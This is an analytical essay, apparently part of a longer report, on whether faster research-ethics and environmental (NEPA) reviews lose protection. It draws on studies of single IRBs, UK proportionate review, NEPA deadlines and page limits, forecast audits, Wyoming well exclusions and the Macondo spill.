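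None of these studies measured safety. They recorded days, workload and opinions, but not injuries or the flaws that each arrangement missed. HHS nevertheless asserts that having dozens of sites review an identical document adds burden "without any corresponding benefit to research participants". That may be true, but GAO had found in 2023 that the department's agencies had never assessed how well boards protect people, so the claim rests on reasoning rather than measurement.

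### Ten boards or one?

Local boards know things that an outsider has to ask about. One administrator told Corneli and colleagues that a central board might ask about a researcher's conflicts of interest without knowing the history. Someone at the site was also better placed than a board in another state to notice the unlicensed doctor in the Texas drug trial. But a hospital can act on local knowledge without repeating the ethics review, as long as someone there is still responsible for looking for such problems.

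The other argument for local review is that more people read the protocol. An official in the same interviews said that one board out of 14 would sometimes spot a risk missing from a study, and the correction would then spread to the other sites. With a single board, the official said, "Less eyes can mean less opportunities to catch something."

However, local reviews also wasted hours and produced inconsistent consent forms, as the previous section described. Bhatt complained that one board will find a particular issue in a protocol and another will find "a totally different one". If the issues are real, though, that difference is the best argument for having several boards, because extra boards would add little if they all found the same flaw. The strength of this argument depends on how many of the issues are real, and in the Veterans Affairs study most of the requested changes concerned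 wording.

Suppose a trial with a serious flaw goes to ten sites, each with its own board, and each board has a 60% chance of catching the flaw. On average, four sites run the flawed trial. If one board of the same skill decides for all ten, the average is still four, but there is a 40% chance that all ten sites are exposed and a 60% chance that none are. With separate boards that judge independently, all ten sites are exposed only about once in 10,000 such trials, but at least one is exposed more than 99% of the time.

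Which of these is worse depends on how quickly an injury stops the trial. If an injury at one site quickly stops the trial everywhere, the single board may be safer, since it gives a 60% chance that nobody is ever exposed. If the harm appears only years later, after all the exposed sites have finished enrolling, the average number of exposed sites is the same either way, but a single board carries a much larger risk of harm at all ten.

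Ten boards give far more protection if a warning from any one of them is acted on at every site, because a flaw then gets through only when all ten miss it. This works only if somebody passes the warning on in time. At the Veterans Affairs clinics, the slowest approval came more than two years after the fastest, so a late reviewer's warning could have come too late for people who had already enrolled elsewhere.

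A single board's advantage is that it can examine the protocol more thoroughly. On the detection curve from the first section, with k = 0.3 a day, a board needs about 3 days to have a 60% chance of finding the flaw, so ten boards spend about 30 days in total. One board that examines the protocol for 9 days misses the flaw only 6% of the time. The average number of exposed sites falls from 4 with ten boards to 0.6 with one, in less than a third of the total review time.

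A longer examination does not help a board find flaws it cannot recognise. Suppose the board cannot recognise 30% of serious flaws, perhaps because no member understands a new class of drug, but finds enough of the others to detect 60% of all serious flaws. Tripling the examination would then catch nearly all the flaws the board can recognise and none of the rest.

| Arrangement | Days of examination | Chance that all ten sites are exposed | Average number of sites exposed |
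|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate boards | 30 | 0.01% | 4 |
| Ten boards that share every warning | 30 | 0.01% | 0.001 |
| One board, same depth | 3 | 40% | 4 |
| One board, three times the depth | 9 | 6% | 0.6 |
| Ten boards that share warnings but have the same blind spot | 30 | 30% | 3 |
| One board, three times the depth, with that blind spot | 9 | 30% | 3 |

The last two rows give the same result. If boards share the same training and templates, ten of them protect participants no better than one thorough board, and cost more than three times as much. If their blind spots differ, replacing them with one board loses some protection that extra days cannot restore, though outside expertise might. An investigator told Corneli and colleagues that a national board could fill a panel with research oncologists, whereas at a single hospital most of the oncologists would be named on the application.

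In the same set of interviews, an investigator argued that a central board helps most by replacing the worst local reviews with average ones. It also replaces the best local reviews with average ones. If five boards catch the flaw 90% of the time and five catch it 30% of the time, 4 sites are exposed on average, the same as with one board that catches it 60% of the time. The gain comes from choosing a board that is better than the average of those it replaces, or from giving it more time.

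Some institutions have found a compromise. One in the NIH interviews, which was reviewing a study with contentious ethical issues, held a separate consultation day where the relying sites could raise concerns before its board decided. This took extra work, but it let several groups consider the protocol while leaving the decision to one board. Holding consultation days only for the riskiest studies would keep most of the time savings.

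### Standard forms and standard judgement

A single IRB standardises the decision itself, but it is possible to standardise much less, such as the form researchers fill in or the threshold for a full review.

Consent forms are easy to standardize. Most of the forms in the lung-injury trial lacked a required element, and a common template could have supplied what was missing. A template can also repeat an omission at every site, but because the template is short and public, many people can check it.

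Other requirements are hard to put in a template. Between 2004 and 2009, a trial at 22 US sites assigned premature infants to lower or higher oxygen levels, both within the medical guidelines of the time. Fewer infants in the lower group developed a blinding eye disease, but more of them died. According to GAO, federal officials concluded in 2013 that the lead site's board had approved a consent form that omitted "reasonably foreseeable" risks, including death. The officials put their enforcement action on hold while they developed guidance on what that phrase means, and they were still working on it in January 2023. A checklist can remind a board to ask whether the form covers the foreseeable risks, but someone still has to decide which risks those are.

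Exemption tools standardise the decision about whether a study needs review, based on the researcher's answers to online questions. The UK's health service offers one for deciding whether a project needs to go to an ethics committee. In 2015 the US government proposed letting researchers rely on such a tool to declare their own studies exempt. It left the idea out of the revised Common Rule in 2017, but widened the kinds of study that qualify as exempt.

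Boards' decisions are a weak test of a tool's answers because the boards disagree with one another. Of the 68 hospitals in the study of intensive care nurses, 14 called it exempt, 12 sent it to the full board, and about 42 expedited it. Any tool that gave one answer for that study would have matched at most 62% of the boards, and two boards chosen at random would have agreed only 45% of the time. A tool can therefore disagree with many boards and still be as reliable as they are.

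If the tool declares a risky study exempt, the study gets no examination at all. That matters much more for safety than sending a harmless survey to a board, which delays the survey by a few weeks. A useful test would give the tool studies that experts had already judged risky and count how many it exempts. Researchers who want the exemption should answer the questions in the test, because the tool can only be as accurate as the answers it gets.

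#### Proportionate review in the UK

The UK uses both standard criteria and human judgement to decide which studies need a full review. One committee's opinion covers all the health service sites in a study. Studies that raise no material ethical issues, such as anonymous questionnaires on non-sensitive topics, can go to a small subcommittee instead of a full meeting. The subcommittee's target is 21 days, compared with 60 for a full review. The Health Research Authority, which runs the service in England, uses a standard list of criteria to decide which studies qualify, and the subcommittee can pass a study on to a full committee if it was wrongly sorted.

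Meeting the 21-day target would show that low-risk studies move faster, but not whether the smaller group misses more flaws. The safety case for the system is that it frees time for difficult studies. If 1% of 100 simple files and 10% of 100 difficult files have a serious flaw, reviewers who spend 4 days on every file would miss 3.3 flaws, based on the detection curve. Spending 2 days on each simple file and 6 on each difficult one would take the same total time, and they would miss 2.2.

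That gain depends on sorting the files correctly. Each difficult file sent down the short route gets 2 days instead of 6, and the advantage disappears once about 29 of the 100 difficult files are missorted this way. It also disappears if managers use the time saved on simple files to cut the budget instead of giving that time to the difficult ones.

Making the committees' judgements agree is a different and more doubtful aim. The Health Research Authority has sent the same application to several committees and compared their minutes. This can expose a committee that makes eccentric demands but, as with the 44 boards in the asthma trial, agreement may only mean that every committee missed the same thing.

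### Boards that compete for customers

A single IRB can belong to a university or an independent company, and the companies' share of reviews has grown. GAO found that independent boards reviewed 25% of the research on investigational drugs in FDA data in 2012 and 48% in 2021, although the pandemic may have inflated the later figure by disrupting university research. Two firms backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92% of the independent boards' share in 2021, or roughly 44% of the total. Each firm may have many reviewers on separate panels, but if it trains them all the same way, they could miss the same problem in many trials.

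These boards compete partly on speed. Among the boards GAO interviewed, four independent ones took about a week to reach a first review, while three affiliated with universities and other institutions took 3 to 8 weeks. Two independent boards reported taking about 3 weeks from submission to final approval, and two affiliated boards reported about 18 weeks. The sample is too small to generalise from, and the studies may have differed in difficulty.

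Much of that speed need not come from less examination. Independent boards often meet at least once a week, and they can pay their members, whereas university boards rely largely on volunteers with other jobs. Moving from monthly to weekly meetings cuts the average wait for a meeting from about 15 days to 3 or 4, even if reviewers read just as much. University boards may also spend time improving a study's design, which can make the research better without making it safer.

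Several experts shared the worry Coast had raised. They told GAO that for-profit boards may be more inclined to approve a protocol, and to do it quickly, to satisfy a client. Many companies try to separate their business operations from the review, and five of the six independent boards that GAO asked don't let people involved in those operations serve as members. Some experts told GAO there is little evidence on whether such practices lead to more ethical decisions.

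FDA inspections are a weak indicator of quality. Between fiscal years 2010 and 2021, 7% of inspections of independent boards led to the most serious finding, compared with 4% of inspections overall. However, the most common problems in the FDA's letters to boards were poor minutes and missing written procedures, which don't show that a board missed a danger to participants.

Single review also gives companies more reason to shop for a lenient board, because one approval can now open every hospital to a study. When each hospital had its own board, a lenient one gained the company only one site. Hospitals now have less say. An administrator told Corneli and colleagues that institutions used to know which boards they were dealing with and could "pick and choose", but now had to accept the arrangement or lose the money.

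Experts have suggested giving boards mock protocols to see whether they identify the main ethical problems. A hospital could learn something about an unfamiliar board from the results before having to rely on it, but GAO found that few had studied or adopted the idea.

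## What makes environmental reviews slow, and what have deadlines and page limits changed?

Environmental reviews are slow partly because a federal agency reviewing a mine or a power line has to gather much of the evidence itself, by surveying wildlife, modelling groundwater, and consulting other agencies and the public. An ethics board, by contrast, reads a protocol that somebody else has written. Because part of the time an environmental review takes is spent examining the project, a deadline can cut that work as easily as it can cut time spent waiting.

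### How a review proceeds

Most actions that need federal approval or money fall under a categorical exclusion. The agency checks that the action belongs to one of its listed classes and that no extraordinary circumstances make it riskier than usual. This takes days or weeks. When the agency isn't sure that the effects would be insignificant, it writes an environmental assessment. The assessment can end in a finding of no significant impact, sometimes with conditions that keep the damage from becoming significant. Otherwise, the agency decides to write an environmental impact statement, the most thorough kind of review.

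*Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation* (Ruple, Pleune and Heiny, 2022) describes the stages of an environmental impact statement. The agency publishes a notice of intent, and anyone may raise concerns or suggest other ways of achieving the project's aim. The agency then writes a draft that compares the proposal with the alternatives and with doing nothing. After a round of public comment, it publishes a final statement and a record of decision.

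Opponents can then sue. The judge decides only whether the agency examined the project's environmental effects properly, not whether the project is good for the environment. In *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time?*, Thomas, Howe and colleagues (2026) quote the Supreme Court's summary that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". If the review fell short, the court can cancel the approval and send the review back to the agency to do the missing work.

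### How many reviews take each route, and how long they last

Environmental impact statements get most of the attention but make up only about 1% of reviews, according to *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), a report by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA. The rest are environmental assessments and categorical exclusions. The pattern is similar at the Forest Service, one of the few agencies with good records of all three types of review. Fleischman, Struthers and colleagues (2020) found that 82.3% of its 33,976 decisions between 2005 and 2018 used exclusions and 1.9% went through a statement. The median review took 131 days.

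Zapatka and Landau (2026) found in *NEPA by the Numbers* that 91% of about 32,000 energy reviews were exclusions. They did the study for the Clean Air Task Force, a non-profit that campaigns for clean energy. Many of the exclusions cover research grants and administrative tasks, so the share of construction projects that get the short route is probably smaller.

Official durations for statements run from the notice of intent to the final statement.

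| Year the agency finished | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time (years) | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Finished within two years | 24% | 30% | 39% | 41% | 33% | 41% |

Averages are higher than medians because a few reviews take extremely long. Of the 1,903 statements that agencies finished between 2010 and 2024, 542 took two years or less, and 15 took between 13 and 14 years. Reviews therefore look slower when someone quotes an average of about four years instead of the latest median of 2.2 years.

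There are no comparable government-wide figures for assessments. The Department of Transportation reported an average of 9.6 months for those it started and finished between 2021 and 2023. That average leaves out every assessment still unfinished at the end of 2023, so the true average was almost certainly longer.

### Where the years go

None of these figures measures how long anyone spent examining a project. The Council on Environmental Quality could not subtract pauses because agencies have not consistently recorded them.

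The best evidence on what slows reviews comes from a study by Ruple and colleagues of more than 41,000 Forest Service decisions from 2004 to 2020. They tried to predict how long each decision would take from its level of review, type of activity, region and starting year, but these factors together explained only 25% of the variation. Statements usually took longer than assessments, and assessments longer than exclusions, but a surprising number of exclusions took longer than the median assessment. So moving a project to a lower level of review may save much less time than reformers expect. Speed also differed between regions that apply the same law, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

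To look for other causes of delay, Ruple and colleagues examined the three slowest activities, which were land exchanges, oil projects and forest plans. Government audits and other research pointed to missing staff and expertise, unstable funding, changing markets and the demands of other laws. These explanations are plausible, but the statistical model included no measure of staffing. Some of the unexplained 75% may simply reflect that some oil projects are harder to assess than others.

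Researchers also disagree about staffing. Heller (2020), in *Forest Service*, reported that Fleischman blamed shortages of staff, money or both. *Response to the Journal of Forestry Article*, a published reply to the study by Fleischman and colleagues, found that the budgets supporting NEPA work had been flat or rising. Both could be right, because the Forest Service itself described a drastic shift of money and personnel to fighting wildfires, and a budget for reviews doesn't help much if the specialists are away fighting fires. In a busy office, losing even a few of them can lengthen the queue sharply.

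Applicants cause some of the delay themselves. The *Quarterly Agency Performance Report* (2026) by the Permitting Council, which coordinates federal reviews of large infrastructure projects, describes a pause in the review of the Grain Belt Express power line. The project's sponsor requested the pause in August 2025, after the Energy Department ended a conditional commitment to guarantee a loan, and the review resumed in January 2026. A tribal broadband project had finished its review, but the review was reopened when Sioux City asked for design changes. Five apartment projects overran a one-year deadline, but the housing department told Congress that it had spent no more than seven months on any of the reviews. The applicants had taken 6 to 8.5 months to submit their final applications.

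Other laws add time that people often blame on NEPA. Agencies use the NEPA document to coordinate permits and consultations under laws that protect water, endangered species and historic sites, and those duties would remain if Congress repealed NEPA. In a survey that Ruple and colleagues cite, officials at three departments and agencies named factors outside NEPA as the cause of delay 68% to 84% of the time, though they have an obvious interest in blaming others. Still, an earlier comparison of protected-habitat designations found that those with a NEPA review took 93 days less on average than those without one, which is hard to explain if NEPA is the main obstacle.

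The last big cause of delay is fear of being sued. *The Price of Speed* (Xuereb, 2026) cites one estimate of about 115 suits a year, or one for every 450 decisions, and another that about 30% of projects needing a statement end up in court. The first rate is much lower because it includes tens of thousands of exclusions that nobody would bother to challenge. Officials writing a statement have to consider the 30% risk. A federal judge quoted by Thomas and colleagues complained that agencies spend years writing thousands of pages "in an attempt to stave off litigation". Writing for a judge makes the review longer without necessarily finding more problems, although some of the detail that courts demand is probably worth having.

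### The reforms since 2023

In June 2023 Congress limited environmental assessments to one year and 75 pages, and environmental impact statements to two years and 150 pages, or 300 pages if the proposal is extraordinarily complex. Appendices don't count towards the page limits. The Council on Environmental Quality (2025) wrote in a letter to Congress that an agency can extend a deadline by as much time as the review needs, after consulting the applicant, but must report the deadlines it misses. Thomas and colleagues call the deadlines soft, though courts can enforce the two-year limit.

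In February 2025 the White House withdrew the NEPA regulations that had guided every agency since 1978, and the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* made this final in January 2026. Agencies now rely on their own procedures. The Interior Department went furthest, adopting emergency procedures in April 2025 that allow about 14 days for an assessment of an energy or mining project and about 28 days for a statement. In June it moved most of its ordinary procedures into a nonbinding handbook. The Department of Agriculture, which includes the Forest Service, stopped requiring agencies to publish a draft statement and confirmed that applicants may write the review documents.

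In May 2025, the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* on an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal board that licenses railways had published a 600-page statement with about 3,000 pages of supporting analysis. An appeals court cancelled the board's approval because it had not fully analysed the extra drilling the line would encourage in Utah or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. All eight participating justices voted to reverse that decision, and five of them joined an opinion that went further.

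Under the opinion, judges must defer to an agency's choices about scope and detail as long as they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". Agencies need not analyse projects that are separate in time or place from the one under review. Judges should not automatically cancel an approval because its review has a defect. The ruling gives agencies less reason to write defensively, but it also lets them leave out effects that an earlier court might have made them examine. Thomas and colleagues report that a federal appeals court cited it a week later.

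In July 2025 Congress gave applicants the option to pay 125% of the expected cost of a review in return for a faster one. Whether this shortens the queue depends on how agencies use the money. Other applicants won't have to wait longer if agencies hire more reviewers, but they will if agencies move existing reviewers onto the paid projects.

In June 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed rules that would apply the 2023 limits and the court's narrower scope to its own reviews and make exclusions easier to create. The direct effect may be small. Much of the agency's work is exempt from NEPA, including all its permits and regulations under the Clean Air Act (Guillén, 2026, *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules*).

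### Have the limits made reviews faster?

Agencies were already finishing environmental impact statements faster before the limits existed. The median time fell by 1.1 years between 2019 and 2021, and by only another 0.3 years by 2024. The share finished within two years rose only from 39% to 41% after 2021.

The 2024 figures are also too early to test the deadline. A statement that came out in 2024 after the median 26 months must have begun by the end of October 2022, seven months before Congress acted. The deadline may have hurried reviews already under way, but a fair test would follow every statement begun in a given year, including those still unfinished. The Council on Environmental Quality suggests survival analysis, a statistical method that can handle unfinished cases.

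The official count of missed deadlines is also inconclusive. Agencies reported 153 late assessments and 2 late statements between June 2023 and June 2025, and the Army Corps of Engineers accounted for 85 of the assessments. The Council on Environmental Quality compiled the list from voluntary submissions, and it omits the Interior Department. It also doesn't include the number of assessments finished on time, so no one can calculate a failure rate from it. The figure for statements is nearly meaningless because a statement begun on the day the law took effect wasn't due until the last day of the count.

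Many large projects are still falling behind schedule. At the end of March 2026, the Permitting Council had schedules for 46 active projects, which get special coordination to keep them on time. One schedule was shorter than first planned, 22 had not changed and 23 were longer, 14 of them by more than a year. Sponsors chose some of these delays, as with the Grain Belt line.

Page limits have had a clearer effect. Zapatka and Landau found that the median length of energy-related statements fell from 260 pages to 212 after the 2023 law, while assessments stayed about the same length. Of the statements finished since then, 35% still exceed even the 300-page limit. The study did not measure appendices, where agencies can put material that no longer fits in the main text. In the railway case, the appendices were five times as long as the statement, so the 48-page drop could reflect better editing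 or longer appendices, without any reduction in work.

### Was the work saved, moved or dropped?

Some methods save time without making reviews less thorough. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finished the environmental review of a reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, in 17 months, and credits this partly to running its reviews at the same time instead of one after another. Three reviews of 6, 9 and 12 months would take 27 months in sequence but 12 in parallel. This works only if the agency has enough staff and the reviews don't depend on each other's results.

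Agencies can also examine shared questions once, in a programmatic review of a whole plan or a group of similar projects. Each project then gets a shorter, tiered review that builds on it. For clean-energy projects, Zapatka and Landau found a median of 593 days for a tiered statement and 1,087 for an ordinary one. The programmatic statement itself took 914. If these medians hold, each tiered statement saves 494 days, so two of them save more time than the programmatic statement took. But if the first project has to wait for both stages, it takes 1,507 days, 420 more than with an ordinary statement.

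Tiered assessments took 734 days, compared with 421 for ordinary ones, so they save time only when the project would otherwise have needed a full statement. All these samples are small, and agencies may choose tiering for projects that were already simpler. Only 12% of the clean-energy assessments and statements in the data were programmatic or tiered, so agencies could try these approaches more widely.

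Deadlines also encourage agencies to move work ahead of the review's official start. If a developer spends eight months on surveys before the notice of intent instead of after it, the official duration falls by eight months, but construction starts no sooner. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Environmental Adviser Sees Permitting Plans Taking Shape* quotes Katherine Scarlett, who chairs the White House council, as wanting software that returns incomplete applications "before the agency staff even get involved". That could save reviewers a lot of time, because agencies now send some applications back repeatedly, but the statistics would then leave out some of the applicant's waiting.

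The Interior Department's 28-day statement is an extreme case. A review that lasts from October to November can't include a spring fish count unless the applicant has already done one. When applicants collect the evidence and write the document, they have more influence over what the review looks for. If they survey the wrong stretch of river, a reviewer can check the survey thoroughly and still find nothing.

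Recent changes have also removed parts of the review itself. The new Agriculture rules no longer require agencies to consider cumulative impacts, the combined effects of a project and others around it. Without a published draft, outsiders cannot correct the analysis before it is final. After *Seven County*, an agency that licenses an oil railway can leave the effects of drilling out of its review. Some of this work was surely padding, but cutting it means looking for fewer things. Based on the detection curve in the first section, that misses more problems than removing a queue does.

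### Does anyone lose protection?

EPA (2026) says that its proposal leaves every environmental standard in place: "What changes is the process, not the protections." This is literally true, because NEPA sets no limits on pollution, and a project that gets a quick review must still comply with the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and other environmental laws. If long reviews mostly repeated what those laws already require, the public would lose very little from shortening them.

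Xuereb replies that the review process itself protected people. In this view, NEPA forces agencies to find out about risks and gives people nearby a chance to object. Weakening it saves the developer time but shifts the burden of development to those people, who may not be told about the risks. Xuereb's main historical example is the 1969 oil spill off Santa Barbara, the year before NEPA took effect. Officials had granted construction permits for the platform without a hearing and had let the company use 239 feet of protective casing where federal law required 300. The spill harmed local people and wildlife. But the example also supports the other side, because the rule that would have addressed the danger already existed and officials waived it.

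The disagreement is about effects that no other law covers. Researchers could compare statements from before and after the reforms, list the effects that only the earlier ones examined, and check whether another permit deals with each. If other permits deal with nearly all of them, EPA is right that little has been lost. The drilling in the railway case would be a good place to start. The railway board argued that it had no authority over drilling, so the answer depends on whether the agencies with that authority examine the combined effect of all the new wells.

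It would also help to count the conditions that agencies attach to approvals, such as moving a road or shrinking a pit, for similar projects that began shortly before and after each change. Measuring time from the first application to the start of construction would include work moved ahead of the notice. If projects start sooner with as many useful conditions as before, the reforms have saved work. If the conditions disappear and neighbours later suffer damage that the older reviews would have predicted, Xuereb is right. Checking for that damage will require inspections after construction and take years.

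## Do environmental reviews prevent damage, and do the fast routes miss it?

An environmental review can predict a project's effects correctly, get the developer to change the project, and prevent damage, but none of these guarantees the others. An agency may correctly forecast that a dam will destroy a salmon run and approve the dam anyway. A company may also move a road out of a marsh because of a forecast that turns out to be poor. Researchers know a fair amount about how often projects change, less about whether forecasts come true, and very little about how much damage reviews prevent.

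### How often do the forecasts come true?

Auditing a forecast means comparing it with what happened after construction. *Monitoring and Post-auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Dipper, 1998) surveyed the published audits and found that auditing was not widespread.

An American audit from the 1980s checked 239 forecasts from 29 environmental impact statements. Few were plainly wrong, and the auditor found even fewer effects that the statements had missed. But only 30% of the forecasts were clearly close to the outcome, and almost as many counted as accurate mainly because they were vague.

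Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, collected 865 predictions from 28 British projects. They could check only 488, of which 79% were accurate or nearly so. The share of all 865 that were accurate or nearly so could be anywhere from about 45% to 88%, depending on how many of the other 377 were.

Australian results look worse. R. C. Buckley reviewed 181 statements and found the predictions less than 50% accurate, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*. More recently, the Australian Conservation Foundation, a campaign group, compared fossil fuel projects' greenhouse gas emissions with what their developers had estimated before approval. One project in five emitted far more than its estimate, in some years 20 times as much (The Conversation, *1 in 5 fossil fuel projects overshoot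 their original estimations for emissions*). Two in three estimates were off by more than 25%, though some of those projects emitted less than forecast.

These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the three countries, because one auditor may accept a forecast if the effect went in the right direction, while another may accept it only if the number was close. The audits also provide little evidence about speed, because none of them compared quick reviews with slow ones.

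For safety, the effects that nobody predicted matter more than the accuracy of the predictions. The American audit is only partly reassuring about such effects, because the auditor had to rely on whatever data existed years later, and people are unlikely to have measured an effect that nobody predicted.

### How often does a review change the project?

Changes to projects are easier to count than prevented damage. In the early 2000s, Aalborg University evaluated environmental assessment for the Danish environment ministry. In about half of the cases, developers had altered the project before formally applying. More than 90% of the projects changed during the formal process, though mostly in minor ways.

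In *Mission Impossible*, Kørnøv, Christensen and Nielsen traced where suggestions came from in 36 of these Danish assessments, which took 22 months on average. People raised issues about the projects 725 times, and more than 80% of these came from the two public hearings. For factories and other industrial projects, only 11 of 116 came from the ordinary administrative and political handling. The authorities were already dealing with many of the topics, so the hearings did not uncover 80% of the problems. But dropping a hearing to save time would remove one of the two stages at which most of the outside criticism arrives.

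Much of that criticism had little effect on the final permit. The Danish assessments first considered a broad range of topics, including landscape, wildlife and culture, but the permit conditions mostly covered what existing environmental laws already regulated. None of the assessments examined cumulative effects. Kørnøv and colleagues suggest that officials lacked methods for the softer topics, or were unsure whether they had the power to regulate them. The overlap between permit conditions and existing laws gives some support to the EPA's argument in the previous section that other laws provide most of the protection.

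American evidence is more favourable to the review itself. *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate* (Ruple and Capone, 2016) compared oil and gas companies' original proposals in four western states with the versions agencies approved after an impact statement. The approved versions did substantially less environmental harm. Most of the reduction came between the draft statement and the final one, and reductions were larger when agencies considered more alternatives. The Department of Agriculture no longer requires a published draft, so the step that preceded most of the improvement in these projects is now optional.

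The review may not have caused all of the reductions. Other laws, new drilling technology and changing prices also shrink projects, although Ruple and Capone concluded that such factors could not explain the whole change. Companies may also ask for more than they want so that they have something to give up.

A review can also tighten the rules for a whole region. Ruple and Capone (2017), in *NEPA, FLPMA, and Impact Reduction*, studied 16 impact statements for federal land-use plans. The revised plans placed more protective conditions on how companies may use the land surface, and neither jobs nor the pace of drilling changed by a statistically significant amount. With only 16 statements, the study could have missed a moderate drop in either.

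### Why a review can work without refusing anything

The changes Danish developers made before applying suggest that the prospect of review can deter damaging plans. A company that expects questions about a wetland may avoid the wetland from the start. The project then passes review easily, and a critic who reads the official record may conclude that the review was unnecessary.

Much of this happens informally. *The ‘grey’ assessment practice of IA screening* surveyed 121 Danish practitioners and found that officials and developers commonly adjust a proposal together before or during screening, the step that decides whether it needs a full assessment. They pay attention to neighbours and protected areas when they do this. Practitioners reported that the motives include concern for the environment as well as avoiding the expense of a full assessment.

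Suppose delay costs a company $50,000 a month and a full assessment takes 12 months longer than the short route. The company will pay up to $600,000 to redesign the project so that it qualifies for the short route. If a reform cuts the difference to 3 months, the company will pay only up to $150,000. Speeding up the full assessment therefore weakens the incentive to redesign, even if the assessment remains just as thorough. Keeping reviews slow is a poor way to preserve that incentive, because delay also hurts companies whose projects can't be redesigned. It would be better to make the short route depend on features that reduce harm.

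Thresholds of this kind can also encourage companies to understate the size of their projects. US law exempts some oil and gas projects that disturb less than five acres. Capone and Ruple (2017), in *NEPA and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 Statutory Categorical Exclusions*, looked at 15 approvals under this exemption in Wyoming and found that ten left out pipelines, power lines or other equipment that the wells might need later. Five of those ten already exceeded four acres. Capone and Ruple don't accuse the companies of cheating, but the missing equipment could have pushed some of the projects over the limit.

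### Do wells on the fast route do more damage?

Capone and Ruple also made the most direct comparison of fast and slow routes. In 2005 Congress created several exclusions for oil and gas wells on federal land, to speed up permits. The most common one covers new wells in fields that companies have already developed, if the drilling was foreseen in a land-use plan or review from the past five years. The agency in charge, the Bureau of Land Management, does not have to notify the public. It initially held that it could use these exclusions even for wells with significant environmental effects, which ordinary exclusions do not allow.

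The study covers every oil and gas approval that the bureau's office in Buffalo, Wyoming, issued between 2011 and 2014. For each one, Capone and Ruple recorded how much land the permit allowed the company to clear or dig up at the start. The table compares the common exclusion with the environmental assessment.

| | Exclusion | Environmental assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 77 | 82 |
| Wells per decision | 3.6 | 11.7 |
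| Acres disturbed per well | 8.31 | 4.45 |
| For roads | 3.34 | 1.71 |
| For well pads | 4.03 | 1.70 |

Wells on the fast route disturbed almost twice as much land, though the difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.055). The difference in well pads was far too large for chance to explain. The real gap may be wider, because 43% of the exclusions left out pipelines and other equipment that the wells would probably need.

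Capone and Ruple think that companies on the fast route plan one small group of wells at a time and so build more roads than they need. An assessment that covers a dozen wells can require them to share roads and storage tanks. Project size alone could also explain the gap, since a company planning 12 wells has reason to share roads even without a review. But the fast route may itself make projects smaller, because a company that can get quick approval for three wells at a time has less reason to submit a plan for all 12.

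Capone and Ruple also report 2.70 acres per well for 13 large projects that went through a full impact statement, but the underlying figures are inconsistent. They list 47,045 wells and a total of about 23,400 acres, which would be half an acre per well, and they give the largest single project as 55,150 acres, more than that total. The totals for exclusions and assessments roughly match the averages in the table.

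Disturbed land is a reasonable but incomplete measure of harm. The bureau expects about 82% of the disturbance in this area to last for the life of the project, and roads break up habitat and let soil wash into streams. But the permits only show what companies were allowed to disturb, and nobody checked what they actually did or how the wildlife fared.

### The Macondo well

On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven people died and about 4.1 million barrels of oil entered the sea. Regulators had approved BP's plan for the well under a categorical exclusion, and many people took this as proof that a shortcut had caused the disaster.

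*The 2010 Oil Spill* (Alexander 2011), a report for Congress, counts four reviews covering the well by the Minerals Management Service, the agency that leased the seabed. In April 2007 the agency finished two full impact statements, one on its national leasing programme and one on 11 lease sales in the Gulf. That October it assessed the sale that included BP's block. The agency did not use an exclusion until spring 2009, when BP submitted its exploration plan.

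By law, the agency had 30 days to decide on an exploration plan. After the spill, the Interior Secretary asked Congress to extend the deadline to 90. But the deadline can't be the whole explanation, because the agency wrote environmental assessments for exploration plans outside the western and central Gulf under the same limit.

The exclusions were also old. The Council on Environmental Quality's *CEQ Report Reviewing MMS OCS NEPA Implementation*, the White House review of August 2010, traces them to 1981 and 1986. Companies had drilled at least 330 deepwater wells in the Gulf by 1986, and 3,754 by 2010. The exclusion for exploration plans made an exception for "relatively untested" deep water but did not define the phrase, and by 2009 an official could honestly have regarded deepwater drilling as routine.

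#### How a large spill fell between the reviews

The officials who applied the exclusion checked for shipwrecks, marine sanctuaries and other fixed features. They did not analyse a spill, because the impact statements had already done so. Those statements modelled spills of 1,500 barrels from a platform and 4,600 from a pipeline, based on past accidents. The real spill was almost 900 times as large as the modelled pipeline spill. The statements also concluded that oil from a deepwater spill would mostly break down before it reached the shore.

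Courts had allowed agencies to put off analysing larger spills. In the 1980s, opponents of Arctic drilling wanted the government to analyse a spill of more than 100,000 barrels before selling leases, citing a 1979 blowout off Mexico that had released 3.5 million. An appeals court ruled against them because the agency could consider such a spill later, as drilling became more likely. For Macondo, officials at the later stage relied on the earlier analysis, and nobody examined a spill of the size that occurred.

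If the first document in a tiered review is wrong about a shared question, the mistake carries over to every project that relies on that document.

#### Would a longer review have helped?

More time would probably not have prevented the damage if the same officials had spent it on the same questions, because they would only have modeled a 4,600-barrel spill more accurately.

The agency already had the numbers it needed. BP's exploration plan gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day, which would pass 4,600 barrels in about 41 minutes. In an assessment from 2000, the agency had estimated that stopping a deepwater blowout could take 60 to 120 days. At the worst-case rate, 60 days would release 9.7 million barrels, which is about twice what the well actually leaked but a far better guide than 4,600. While the environmental reviewers were finishing their work, another office at the agency compared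 BP's worst case with its spill cleanup plan. The Council on Environmental Quality found no trace of that information in the environmental documents.

The review needed someone to ask for the worst case and combine two existing numbers, which might have taken an afternoon. White House rules had required a worst-case analysis when important information was missing, but the government replaced it with a weaker requirement in 1986.

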